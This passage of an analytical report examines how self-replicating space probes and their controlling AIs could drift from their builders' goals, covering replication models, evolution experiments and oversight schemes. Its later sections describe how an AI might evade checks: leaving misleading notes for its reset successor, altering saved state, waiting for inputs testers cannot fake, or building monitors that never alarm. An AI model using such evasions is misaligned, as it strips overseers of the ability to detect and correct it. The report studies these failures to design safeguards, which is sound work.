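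Skipping checks also lets in more variants. Suppose one copying in a trillion produces an uncaught change with checks, and one in a million without them. Once non-checkers make up a millionth of the fleet, they produce as many new variants as all the other probes together. In a fleet of 10^11 probes, the descendants of a single non-checker with a 1 percent advantage reach that share after about 1,200 generations. When non-checkers make up half the fleet, it produces about 50,000 new variants per generation, up from one every ten generations. The fleet could therefore lose its checks long before most of its other values, and then lose those much faster.

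Selection would remove some checks more readily than others. A variant that skips every test also releases more broken copies, and if it loses more than 1 percent of its offspring this way, it gains nothing. Selection can therefore favor keeping tests that find faults such as cracked bearings. It doesn't favor keeping a test that finds only altered goals, because a probe with altered goals may reproduce perfectly well. Builders could reduce the advantage of skipping the goal test by combining it with a test that probes need in order to reproduce. For example, if a single hash covers the factory instructions and the goals, a variant can't save time by checking only the instructions.

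### How variants spread across space

In an expanding fleet, probes at the frontier compete only with their neighbours for the next stars, whereas the growth formula assumes that a variant at one star competes with every machine in the fleet. Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, worked out that when competition is local, a faster strain takes over a widening sector of the colony while the slower strain still occupies the rest. They confirmed the predicted sector shapes with yeast.

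Their explanation is geometric. At the edge of the sector, the faster strain grows diagonally along the boundary while the slower strain grows straight ahead, and both must reach the same point at the same time. If their speeds are v₁ and v₂, Pythagoras' theorem gives the speed at which the boundary moves sideways:

v⊥ = √(v₁² − v₂²)

With a 1 percent advantage in speed, the boundary moves sideways at 14 percent of the speed of the frontier. In a circular colony, the boundary becomes a spiral, because the frontier gets longer as it advances. If s is now the advantage in speed, a sector that starts when the colony has radius R₀ gains an angle of

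2√(s(2 + s)) ln(R/R₀)

by the time the colony reaches radius R.

We can apply the same formula to a galaxy by treating it as a flat disc that probes settle from the centre. In the table, a variant arises when the settled region has a radius of 100 light-years, and the frontier then expands to 50,000 light-years. With hops of 5 light-years, this expansion takes about 10,000 generations.

| Advantage | Generations to parity if 10^11 machines all compete | Share of the frontier gained by the galaxy's edge |
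|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 91% |
| 1% | 2,500 | 28% |
| 0.1% | 25,000 | 9% |
| One in a trillion | 2.5 × 10^13 | 0.0003% |

Spatial separation limits the damage from a large advantage. Within 10,000 generations, a variant with a 1 percent advantage would replace almost every faithful copy in a fully mixed fleet, but it would take over just over a quarter of an expanding frontier. The two sides of its sector would not meet around the frontier and cut off the faithful probes until the frontier had expanded to about 420 billion light-years, far beyond the galaxy.

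But a small advantage can be more dangerous when probes spread through space. After 10,000 generations, a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage would make up only about 0.00002 percent of a mixed fleet, compared with 9 percent of the frontier in the table. Its share of the frontier is larger because it starts early, when there are few probes at the edge. When the settled region has a radius of 100 light-years, its edge has room for only about 125 probes at 5-light-year intervals, and nearly all the probes farther out will descend from them. If a variant with a 1 percent advantage arose when the radius was already 10,000 light-years, it would gain 7 percent of the frontier instead of 28 percent.

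A variant may spread without any advantage. One probe among 125 makes up 0.8 percent of the frontier, and on average its descendants keep that share as the frontier grows. *Spatio-selection in Expanding Bacterial Colonies* describes this effect in simulations, where mutants with no advantage became a significant part of the population in one area. Builders should therefore check the earliest generations most carefully.

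These results assume that nobody can take an occupied star. Many people who discuss space warfare expect defenders to have the advantage, but Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. If attack is easier, a variant could also spread through regions that faithful probes had already settled. Growing faster might not be enough to displace them, because in the mixed populations that Korolev and colleagues model, a slower-growing strain can eliminate a faster one if it competes better under crowded conditions. Faithful probes that helped one another might have this advantage.

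### Whether time and room run out

The number of generations depends on how far each probe travels. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops, which involve many generations, with a model of long-range colonisation that has only a few. If one civilisation launched probes directly at millions of distant galaxies, each probe would be one generation removed from the original. Selection could act only on copies made after the probes arrived.

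Shulman accepted that even a speed penalty of one in a trillion would be too much in an endless universe, since the Locusts would eventually surround the Eudaimonians. But because space is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years can be reached. Korolev and colleagues calculate that if two colonies start a distance l apart and one is faster by a fraction s, the faster one surrounds the slower after the slower has expanded by l/s. If the Locusts and Eudaimonians start 10 light-years apart, Shulman's penalty would let the Eudaimonians expand 10 trillion light-years before they were surrounded. For it to happen within 10 billion light-years, the Locusts' advantage would have to be 1,000 times larger than Shulman's estimate.

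In the calculation, the faster colony spreads in straight lines through its rival's territory, so the result applies to probes that can fly past occupied stars without stopping. Probes that had to settle star by star around the edge of that territory would take far longer to surround their rivals.

Selection can continue after the room to expand runs out, because settled machines wear out and need replacing. If a star system has a million machines and each is rebuilt every 1,000 years, a billion years allows a million generations. That is enough for a variant with an advantage of 0.0014 percent per generation to grow from one machine to half the population. Patience therefore protects the Eudaimonians' values only during the race. Afterwards, happy lives would use resources that a variant could put into copying itself, and the Eudaimonians would need some way to stop that variant from spreading.

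In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), the kinds of colonist that prevail depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe, and compete beyond that. Faithful probes would start with a shared goal and vastly outnumber any new variant, so they could suppress it with little effort if they found it early. But they might not be able to bargain with it. Carlsmith points out that two rivals who both want to use a galaxy can agree not to waste it, but a Locust has no reason to agree because it wants to burn the galaxy.

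### What error correction can track

Forrest Landry, an independent researcher, and Remmelt Ellen, who has written accounts of Landry's work for AI safety researchers, argue that no form of error correction could prevent selection in the long run. A control system has to sense what is happening, model it, predict the effects, compare them with a standard and correct any deviation. But every component has countless small effects on its surroundings, and tracking the effects of one circuit takes several more circuits, which have effects of their own, so they conclude that most effects will go untracked.

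Some components will last longer or be copied more often because of the untracked effects they produce. Ellen and Landry expect such effects to accumulate even if no machine plans it. Since machines tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people do, the effects could gradually make Earth unfit for human life. Landry estimates that this would wipe out ecosystems in less than 500 years.

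A reader objected that a capable AI with good goals would notice the danger and steer away from it. Ellen replied that this assumes the ability to control outcomes, which the argument denies. Shulman made the narrower reply that Ellen had overstated his claim about error-correcting codes. He said the codes let the same programs survive for eons and evaluate later changes, but don't cover every change that learning could produce.

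The argument is weaker than it looks, because selection needs differences that copies inherit. If every probe's furnace leaks the same amount of heat, the leak may harm a planet, but it doesn't help any probe outgrow another. To prevent selection, a checker has to control what passes from parent to copy, which is a much smaller task than tracking every effect of every part.

The argument is stronger where copies inherit things that no checker compares with the original design, such as learned records, worn tools or a half-built mine. Differences in these could accumulate while every signature remained valid. But even if nobody can track every effect, it does not follow that the untracked ones strongly favour one machine over another. If the advantage is one in a trillion, selection would take far longer than 500 years.

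Ellen also suggests that designs which mutate freely could adapt better than rigid ones, so a single group that launched a flexible design might overrun everyone else. This would be a serious advantage while technology was still improving or if probes kept meeting new conditions. It would matter less once designs were close to physical limits, as Hanson assumes in his model. Free mutation also has a drawback, since most random changes to a working machine make it worse.

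Shulman's plan for deferring the payoff requires a probe to carry an instruction that it won't use until the race is over. Landry also doubts that the instruction would survive for billions of years, that the probe would correctly recognise when the race was over, or that such a brief instruction could change almost everything so large a system did. He argues that if the builders specified the instruction fully, it would no longer be small, and the push for speed would remove it.

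The instruction's size is probably not the main problem. Even if it were 1,000 times longer than Shulman guessed, it would take up only a millionth of the memory. On his reasoning, it would then slow the probe by about a billionth, and a single variant without the instruction in a population of 10^11 would need about 25 billion generations to become as common as the original.

A better reason for doubt is that the switch goes unused. A probe with a broken switch copies itself as well as any other until the day it should stop, so selection doesn't remove the fault before then. Codes can preserve the text of the instruction, but after many redesigns the rest of the probe may no longer respond to it. The builders could require each probe to rehearse the switch in a simulation before it releases a copy. A week's rehearsal in every 1,000 years would take about 0.002 percent of the generation,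 so even a value that matters only later would slow copying slightly now.

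## What imperfect replicators have done in experiments and models

Researchers have observed hundreds or thousands of generations of replicators much simpler than probes. Some lost functions that did not help them copy, much as the argument about values that hinder copying predicts. Others hardly changed. Large animals also keep trillions of dividing cells under control for decades.

### A virus that lost the power to infect

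Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria and stores its genes in RNA. In a bacterium, this RNA has to specify the virus's protein coat and part of the replicase, the enzyme that copies it. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the RNA in a test tube with ready-made replicase and raw materials, so it no longer had to specify either protein. They wanted to know what would happen to the RNA molecules "if the only demand made on them is the Biblical ...".

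After 20 minutes of copying, they moved 0.02 millilitres of the tube's 0.25 to a fresh tube, and repeated this 74 times. They gradually cut the copying time to five minutes to favour the molecules that finished first. The RNA had to multiply 12.5-fold between transfers to maintain its numbers, which takes about 3.6 doublings. The experiment therefore covered about 270 doublings in less than 14 hours of copying.

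The RNA stopped producing infectious copies after the fourth transfer. By the 74th, it had lost 83 percent of its length. The shortened RNA grew 2.6 times as fast by weight, and because each molecule was 17 percent of the original size, new molecules appeared about 15 times as fast.

The surviving RNAs kept the stretches that the replicase needs to recognise, and random fragments of the virus could not replicate. The RNA could lose its instructions for making replicase only because the experimenters supplied the enzyme. *RNA World Modeling* describes later experiments in which the RNA had to encode its own replicase. Parasitic RNAs then used the replicase that host RNAs encoded, and the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in regular cycles as new types of each replaced the old.

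Molecules that lost functions had a large advantage in the 1967 experiment because shorter molecules take less time to copy. A probe would gain far less from shrinking its memory. In Freitas's design, copying the memory takes 250 hours out of a 1,000-year generation, so a probe that lost 83 percent of its memory and still worked would save about nine days. Shorter variants also kept appearing in the experiment because the replicase does not proofread. The experiment shows how fast selection can remove a function that slows copying once variants without it exist, but not how often such variants would appear among machines that check their copies.

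### Programs that ran their neighbours' code

The biologist Thomas Ray saw something similar in Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time (*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, 1991). Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. It located its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved that much memory and copied itself into it. Once about 375 programs had filled the memory, Tierra began deleting programs to make room, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

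The programs marked places in their code with short patterns. The pattern 1100 marked the copying routine, and 1110 marked the end of the program. If one bit flipped in instruction 42, 1100 became 1110. The program then identified the start of its copying routine as its own end, calculated its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the routine.

Such an offspring could not copy itself alone. But Tierra let programs read and run, but not overwrite, one another's code, so the short program could use a neighbour's copying routine. It had an advantage over its host because it had little more than half as much code to copy. These parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

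The parasites did not take over completely. When hosts became scarce, parasites could not find a copying routine and died, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts with 79 instructions became immune, until a parasite with 51 instructions got around their immunity. Other programs drove the parasites extinct. When a parasite ran their copying routine, they kept control of its processor and used it to copy themselves. Some of their descendants could reproduce only next to others like themselves, and cheats with 27 instructions exploited that cooperation.

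Ray designed Tierra to produce evolution. He set the copying error rate at one flipped bit per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so between 3 and 8 percent of the original program's offspring contained an error. He thought ordinary machine code might be too brittle to evolve much, because almost any random change stops it from working. He therefore gave Tierra a language with only 32 instructions, so that altered programs would be more likely to run. A probe that runs brittle code and makes an error in one copy in a million would produce working variants far more slowly than Tierra did.

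Tierra's programs dropped functions when the rules favoured small size, but other rules produced large programs. In runs that gave processor time in proportion to length, so that short programs had no built-in advantage, programs with 400 to 800 instructions eventually dominated. When Ray favoured large programs, one run produced some with more than 23,000 instructions.

One of Ray's findings matters even for a fleet with perfect copying. He could stop evolution by setting the mutation rate to zero, but only if there were no parasites. Parasites copied sloppily and moved pieces of code between programs, so new variants kept appearing without any random errors. To stop this, Ray also had to require that offspring match their parents exactly. Comparing each new probe with a signed design would likewise block changes, whether they came from radiation or from another probe.

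### Replicators that hardly evolve

A machine that can copy itself does not necessarily evolve. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze tested this in Avida, another world of self-copying programs. They generated three billion random programs with 8, 15 or 30 instructions and found 170 that could copy themselves and whose offspring could too. They let each evolve for 1,000 generations in a population of 3,600, with an error in about one copy in ten.

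Most of the 170 programs more than doubled their fitness, mainly by copying themselves faster. LaBar and colleagues call the roughly 3 percent that did not "evolutionarily sterile". That label is too strong for our purposes, because a program that became 50 percent fitter would still count as sterile, even though a 1 percent advantage can be enough for a variant to take over a fleet.

Any change to a truly sterile replicator would stop it from copying itself. The Foresight Institute's guideline on encrypted blueprints aims for this. LaBar and colleagues point out that such a fragile replicator might lose to rivals that benefit from mutation. But if every probe in a fleet has an encrypted blueprint, copying errors will not create those rivals, which would have to come from deliberate redesign or from another civilisation.

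How easily a replicator evolves also depends on its design. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2015) sorted programs of fixed length into two classes, one of which was better at speeding up its own copying. They traced the difference to how the copying machinery was built. In the earlier experiments, the program worst at evolving new abilities was one a person had written to start evolution experiments, and it gained any new ability in only one run out of ten. Engineers trying to prevent evolution could presumably make it much rarer than that.

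In Avida, programs can also miscopy themselves without any outside noise. With the random error rate set to zero, all six programs with eight instructions copied themselves perfectly, but none of the 164 longer ones did. The longer programs' own instructions produced altered copies, usually shorter ones. Checking that a stored description is intact would not reveal this kind of fault, because the faulty copying procedure is part of the description.

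### Why whales don't die young of cancer

An animal's cells are like a fleet of machines that share a design and a limit on copying. A cancer starts when one cell loses that limit and passes the loss on to its descendants. Lynch (2025) explains in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)* that more cells and more time should both mean more cancer. This holds among humans, since tall people get more cancer than short people, and old people get more than young people.

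The pattern nearly disappears between species. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* notes that whales weigh 1,000 times as much as humans and mice one-thousandth as much, but their cancer risks do not differ accordingly. This is Peto's paradox, named after the epidemiologist Richard Peto.

Biologists argued in 2025 about whether Peto's paradox is real. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, found that larger species do get more cancer. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025) found the same in 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, although for malignant tumours the effect appeared only after adjusting for length of pregnancy. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had predicted risk in proportion to the number of cells. Simons (2025), in *Peto's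 paradox's relevance is off the scale*, argued that a small rise does not refute the paradox, which is about the absence of an enormous one. Both sides can accept that risk rises with size but by far less than the number of cells would suggest, and this is the important point for a fleet of probes.

Large animals limit cancer in different ways. Elephants have about 20 copies of TP53, a gene that makes damaged cells stop dividing or die, although many of the extra copies are incomplete. *Insights into a long life without cancer* reports that the cells of bowhead whales, which can live for two centuries, need fewer mutations than human cells to become cancerous. But they repair broken DNA more accurately, so fewer mutations build up. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals evolved better control of cell growth as they became larger.

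The improvement can be quite small. An elephant has about 100 times as many cells as a human, but according to a model that *Risk Factors for Development of Canine and Human Osteosarcoma* cites, a mutation rate 2.17 times lower would be enough to compensate. The likely reason is that a cell must go wrong in several ways before it becomes cancerous. If N cells each need k mutations, and each mutation has a small chance u, then the risk is roughly proportional to

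N × u^k

Since 2.17^6 is about 104, the model's figure fits a cancer that needs about six mutations. By the same arithmetic, if a dangerous probe variant could arise only after six independent safeguards had failed, halving each failure rate would make such variants 64 times rarer. Ellery, in *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), calls for several layers of protection beyond his generation counter but says that nobody has explored them yet.

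In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley (2011) uses cancer to argue that probes would be safe. Filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, one for each star, while a human body goes through about 10,000 trillion cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many. Wiley concludes that even without better engineering, a galaxy of probes would have about 1/100,000 of one person's cancer risk. Since up to a quarter of people die of cancer, that would be about 2.5 in a million.

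This counts only the copies needed to reach each star once. If each of 100 billion star systems had a million machines and rebuilt them every 1,000 years, each generation would require 10^17 copies, ten times the number of cell divisions in a human life. A body also has to control its cells for only a few decades, and a cancer normally dies with its host. A runaway line of probes could keep copying itself for as long as it found materials.

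A deeper difference is that competition between animals preserves restraint in their cells. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* notes that defences against cancer use energy and interfere with other functions, which makes them costly values in this report's terms. They survive because almost no cell in the body has descendants after the body dies, except through its sperm or eggs. A cell that divides without limit may outcompete other cells in the body, but an animal prone to such cells tends to leave fewer offspring. Over many millions of years, this competition between animals improved the controls on their cells. A galaxy of probes has no equivalent, because no population of rival fleets has competed in this way, and a probe that drops its restraint can have descendants indefinitely without the rest of the fleet.

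Unlike evolution, probe builders can plan ahead, simulate failures and copy data far more accurately than any cell copies DNA. Wiley is right that biology shows control is possible on a huge scale, but that control evolved through selection against animals in which it failed.

### Sagan and Newman against Tipler

Disagreement about runaway probes was central to the debate over extraterrestrial life in the early 1980s. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts that Tipler based his case against the existence of extraterrestrials on the idea that a wave of probes would be unstoppable. Sagan and Newman agreed that such probes would spread, but argued that this was why nobody would launch them. A mutated probe might attack its makers' home world or ignore the limits on its reproduction, and its descendants could then turn the matter of the galaxy into more probes.

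How alarming this is depends partly on how fast the probes replicate. Centauri Dreams notes that Sagan and Newman assumed much faster replication than Tipler did. Sagan and Newman's explanation for the empty sky has the same weakness as Kowald's, since it requires every civilisation to be cautious.

Tipler had already considered mutation in the paper they were answering. He accepted the danger but thought engineers could plan for it and build in restrictions, which evolution could not do. Wiley, who takes Tipler's side, suggests that these restrictions could make any mutated offspring "a still-birth", and that a simple checksum might be enough. A checksum would deal with most copying errors, but not with deliberate redesign.

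Wiley thinks that fear of runaway probes comes from a prejudice about machines, and argues that if we can't imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer, we shouldn't expect it of equally intelligent probes. This is a fair reply to the image of mindless machines consuming the galaxy, but it is much less reassuring about goal drift. Few people would expect the descendants of even the wisest explorers to have the same goals after 20,000 generations, which for humans is about half a million years.

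Observations of the sky have not settled the argument, and Ellery writes that neither side clearly won. Freitas argued in 1983 that an apparently untouched galaxy rules out only civilisations with rapacious, highly visible technology. We would expect the sky to look empty if nobody had built probes, but also if someone had built probes that stayed restrained and out of sight.

### Predators and prey among the stars

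Mutant probes might also consume other probes for their materials, since refined metal and finished electronics could be easier to use than raw asteroid material. Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested in 2005 that such predators would slow the spread of probes, which might help explain why we see none.

Biologists describe predators and prey with the Lotka–Volterra equations. If x is the number of ordinary probes and y the number of predators, then

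dx/dt = αx − βxy

dy/dt = δxy − γy

The left sides are the rates at which the two populations change. Prey multiply at rate α, and β sets how often predators destroy them. Predators wear out at rate γ, and δ sets how quickly they turn captured prey into new predators. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey. The predators then dwindle and the prey recover. Both populations cycle around the point where x = γ/δ and y = α/β.

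Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Interstellar Probes*, applied equations of this kind to a network of 500 stars. Each star had its own populations of predators and prey, and both kinds of probe travelled between stars. Depending on how fast each population grew and moved, the populations sometimes kept cycling but usually settled into an equilibrium. Large numbers of prey survived, sometimes outnumbering the predators. Forgan concluded that predators would not reduce the number of probes enough to explain why we have not seen any.

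Wiley's simpler objection was that the predators would have trouble catching their prey. Ordinary probes leave each star at full speed and head outwards. A predator that arises behind the frontier travels no faster and also has to stop to build copies. One that stopped less often could catch up in one direction, but not in all directions at once. This protects probes at the frontier but not those that settle down. The galaxy is also finite, so the prey will eventually run out of new stars.

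Both Forgan and the basic equations let predators cycle with their prey. In Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, the mutants replace the original probes altogether. The important change is that a mutant can still mine asteroids as its ancestors did, so it does not starve when prey are scarce. If mutants build copies from raw material at rate A, and ordinary probes wear out at rate B, the equations become

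dx/dt = (α − B)x − βxy

dy/dt = (A − γ)y + δxy

If both kinds can grow by mining alone (α > B and A > γ), the number of mutants never stops rising. Once it passes (α − B)/β, mutants destroy ordinary probes faster than those probes can replace themselves, and the ordinary probes die out.

In an illustrative case, ordinary probes grow by 2 percent per generation, mutants grow by only 1 percent from mining, and β is one in a million. The ordinary probes start to decline once there are 20,000 mutants. A single mutant's descendants would reach that number in about 990 generations by mining alone, and sooner if they also ate other probes. The mutants win even though they mine and build only half as fast. Attacking their relatives gives them an advantage, so they don't have to drop a value that slows replication to gain one.

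Chen, Ni and Ong see this as making predators an even worse explanation for the empty sky, since the galaxy would still fill with probes. But it would be a bad outcome for the builders, because the probes might all have lost their original goals, even if the mission looked successful to an astronomer counting them.

The result does not show how likely this is, because the model starts with mutants that can already hunt, mine and reproduce. It leaves out the chance of a random error producing such a capable machine, which must be tiny if most errors break things. The ordinary probes in the model also never defend themselves, change their behaviour or warn one another. Ray's simple programs evolved immunity to parasites within a single run, and intelligent probes should be able to respond faster.

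### Should a mutant stop copying itself?

Based on their model, Chen, Ni and Ong recommend against programming a probe to stop replicating if it has mutated so much that it no longer recognises its progenitors as "self". By contrast, the Foresight guidelines in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* discourage both mutation outside a sealed laboratory and evolution in self-replicating factories.

The model shows that the rule might backfire if it stops mutants from building copies out of raw material but not out of captured probes. A is then zero, and the populations go back to cycling. The table compares this case with a rule that stops all copying. It uses the earlier numbers, with mutants wearing out at 1 percent per generation and δ set to one in ten million.

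| What mutants can build copies from | Ordinary probes | Mutants |
|---|---|---|
| Raw material and other probes | Die out | Grow without limit |
| Other probes only | Cycle around 100,000 | Cycle around 20,000 |
| Nothing | Grow without limit | Die out |

If builders want as many probes as possible and don't care what those probes pursue, the middle row is the worst, because a fleet that could have filled the galaxy stays at around 120,000 machines. The advice makes sense on that assumption, which Chen, Ni and Ong adopt. But builders who care about their goals would prefer 100,000 faithful probes to a galaxy full of mutants, and the bottom row would suit them better than either. The table therefore supports making the rule cover every kind of copying.

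A more practical weakness is that the rule relies on the mutant to follow it. A change that breaks both the rule and the probe's ability to recognise its relatives would leave the mutant free to multiply. If the two failed independently, and the rule failed in one mutant in 1,000, the rule would still stop the other 999. A parent that tested each offspring before releasing it would not have to rely on the offspring to follow the rule.

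If a probe recognised its relatives by resemblance, an approved upgrade might look foreign enough to make healthy probes stop copying. Checking for the builders' signature instead would avoid this and reduce false alarms. False alarms could give mutants an advantage. If one healthy probe in 1,000 stopped by mistake, a variant without the stopping rule would multiply about 0.1 percent faster.

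## Keeping distant copies in line

A probe that checks itself for drift may miss it, because the same fault can change its goals and break the check. Other machines can do the checking instead, ideally ones that have changed little since the builders tested them. *AGI and Lock-in* describes how an institution run by AI systems could apply this principle, by giving as much power as possible to relatively unchanged systems and as little as possible to those that have acted and learned for a long time.

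### Resets and fresh judges

An AI's operators can return it to the exact state in which it passed its tests. Suppose the AI that runs a probe's mine has a one-in-a-million chance of drifting on any given day. If it runs for 1,000 years without being reset, it has about a 31 percent chance of drifting in that time. If it is reset every night, the chance that it has drifted on a particular day is never more than one in a million. It will still drift about once every 2,700 years, but each lapse will last less than a day.

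Resets also make testing easier, because testers only have to consider what an AI could experience between resets. But a drifted copy may still do lasting harm before the day's reset. It could leave misleading notes for the next day's copy, much as AI agents in experiments passed on drift through their records. It could also alter the saved state, so the reset has to run on hardware that the copy can't control.

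The main drawback is lost experience. If each morning's copy needs three hours to read its predecessor's notes, the mine loses an eighth of its working time. Some knowledge, such as how a particular furnace behaves as it ages, may also be hard to write down. Operators could let the AI learn how the furnace behaves, then test the AI again and save it as the new starting point. But if the tests missed a change in its goals, every later reset would restore the changed goals.

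Hard decisions could go to a fresh copy of the original AI, which would learn only what it needed to judge the case. Whoever summarizes the case can steer the copy's verdict, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest having limited AI systems look for an accurate summary that would make the copy object. Fresh copies could also advise on what to tell later ones.

Using judges takes a lot of computing if they think hard. If one decision in 1,000 goes to five judges, and each uses 100 times as much computation as a routine decision, total computation rises by 50 percent. The judges' knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. After 10,000 years, a copy of the original might need to learn so much history to understand a case that its own goals might shift.

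### Supervisors with less experience

For work that depends on experience a reset would erase, *AGI and Lock-in* recommends supervision by copies that have learned less. A supervisor might not be able to tell whether an engineer's new furnace design is good, but it could see that the furnace would poison a lake. In research, copies that had spent much less time on a topic would have to approve every new idea or design.

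Supervision of this kind could be affordable. In 2022, hardware that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's computing power cost about $10 an hour to rent, according to *AGI and Lock-in*. At that rate, round-the-clock supervision would have cost about $88,000 a year, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect the price to fall.

A supervisor that looks only for obvious catastrophes will miss harm that builds up slowly. For example, it might approve 500 small expansions of a mine that together destroy a valley. Regular tests of the experienced AI's motives could help, but testers can't fake every situation. An AI could behave well until it saw the prime factors of a particular 2,048-bit number, which the testers could not work out. An AI that wanted to misbehave only after 1,000 years of real history might recognise any shorter simulation as a test. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose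 supervising an AI whenever it meets an input that the testers could not have produced.

They also hope for tools that can read an AI's internal activity. A supervisor could then watch for a change of goals without reading the argument that caused it, so the argument would be less likely to change the supervisor's goals too.

### Why votes need independent errors

If drift is random, it should affect only some of the copies, and the others can outvote them. When five judges each err in 1 percent of cases, independently of one another, the chance that exactly three of them err together is

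10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. The 10 is the number of ways to choose three judges out of five. The cases in which four or five err add almost nothing.

The result is very different if the judges also share a flaw that misleads all of them in one case out of 1,000.

| Judges | Wrong verdicts if all errors are independent | Wrong verdicts with the shared flaw as well |
|---|---|---|
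| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Because of the shared flaw, the panel gets at least one verdict in 1,000 wrong on average, however many judges it has. Five judges come close to that limit, so further improvement has to come from making the flaw rarer.

Copies of one saved state share all of its flaws. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends using votes to counter drift only when the drift is effectively random, and suggests using judges with slightly different backgrounds. Different backgrounds help when an error depends on what a judge has recently read, but not when all the judges started with the error. AI systems with separate designs and training would probably share fewer flaws. But the builders would have to give each design the right goals, and a split vote might reflect a difference in values that no judge would regard as an error.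 The judges should also vote before they see one another's answers, because cheating can spread between AI agents that share a record.

For some decisions, a single objection is more useful than a majority. Suppose ten testers examine an AI that has learned a corrupting argument, and the argument has a 90 percent chance of corrupting each tester, independently of the others. The chance that most of the testers stay uncorrupted is about one in 7,000, but the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that if even a few testers raise the alarm, operators could reset the AI and all the testers. This would cause more false alarms. If each of ten uncorrupted testers independently objects by mistake 1 percent of the time, and one objection triggers a reset, nearly one test in ten will end in an unnecessary reset.

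### Armies of identical minds

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered resetting uploaded minds, or emulations, on a huge scale. An organisation could save one emulation and learn about its loyalties through psychological tests, staged situations and inspection of its software. It could then run billions of copies as soldiers, officials and police. After a short period of work, each copy would be replaced with a fresh one from the same saved state, so none would exist long enough to drift far.

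The organisation might do this for profit even if it did not care about drift. It could save a worker at their most rested and alert, then use a fresh copy for each short task. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. In a competitive market, groups whose members accepted deletion, which he called superorganisms, could outbid groups whose members wanted to go on living. Selection tends to remove safeguards that slow copying, but here it could favour one. A probe would benefit less, since much of its work takes centuries and depends on what it has learned at the site.

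Identical minds may still fight. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of one person could each put their own happiness first. A superorganism needs members who care about a shared aim, or who regard the survival of another copy as their own. Some people already hold views like this. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that someone survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.

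Shulman noted that a police force of identical minds could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent totalitarian regime. Such a force could have one officer for every other resident. A superorganism might also start a war that would destroy 90 percent of its members, because it could soon replace them. *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson's reply, places Shulman's paper within a wider argument that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world.

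If the minds matter morally, resets may do enormous harm. Daily resets for 1,000 years would end about 365,000 copies on a single probe, and about 37 quadrillion across a fleet of 10^11. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that frequent resets would raise severe ethical problems for human minds, but suggests that AI systems could possibly be designed so that resets would not harm them. If makers had selected and trained minds to accept deletion, the minds' statements that they do not object would be weak evidence that it does them no harm.

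Operators could at least store the old copies so that someone could restart them later, though this would do little for the copies if nobody ever did. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate that the connections in a human brain would take up 100 terabytes, and cite an experiment that stored data in DNA at 6 × 10^20 bits per gram. At that size and density, all 365,000 copies from one probe would fit in about half a gram of DNA. An archive would also help investigators find when a line of copies began to drift.

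### A response that takes 100 generations

All these safeguards depend on the judge, supervisor or police officer being close by. If a variant appears 1,000 light-years from the builders, the news takes 1,000 years to reach them. A response that travels at 1 percent of the speed of light takes another 100,000 years. Those 101,000 years are about 100 generations in Kowald's model, where each probe spends 500 years travelling and 500 building.

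The variant's descendants could have spread about 500 light-years in every direction where they found free stars. At the 5-light-year spacing in Kowald's model, or one star per 125 cubic light-years, that region contains about four million stars.

Faster ships would shorten the delay. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the response would arrive about 2,010 years after the variant appeared, or after two generations. But if the variant could build equally fast ships, its descendants would spread much faster too.

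Distance also prevents the builders from settling every dispute about what the goals mean. *AGI and Lock-in* tends to favour a central interpreter for a complex goal, because it can put great effort into one careful judgement. The other systems then need only predict the interpreter's answers, follow them and ask when unsure. But a probe 1,000 light-years away would wait 2,000 years for an answer. A civilisation that only wanted to outlive the Sun could avoid this problem by settling a few neighbouring stars, where messages would take a few years. A fleet that spreads across the galaxy has to interpret and enforce its goals locally.

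### When neighbours can contain a variant

Even help from a neighboring star may come too late to stop a variant from launching its first copy. At a distance of 5 light-years, news of the variant takes five years to arrive and a ship takes 500 years to get there, by which time the variant has finished the copy and launched it.

A monitor in the same star system would have the full 500 years of construction to detect the problem, and it would not need its own factory. If the parent spent an extra six months building a small monitor, that would lengthen a 1,000-year generation by only 0.05 percent, though a variant that skipped this step would still have a slight advantage. If possible, the monitor should come from a different line of probes, because a variant that builds its own monitor can build one that never raises the alarm.

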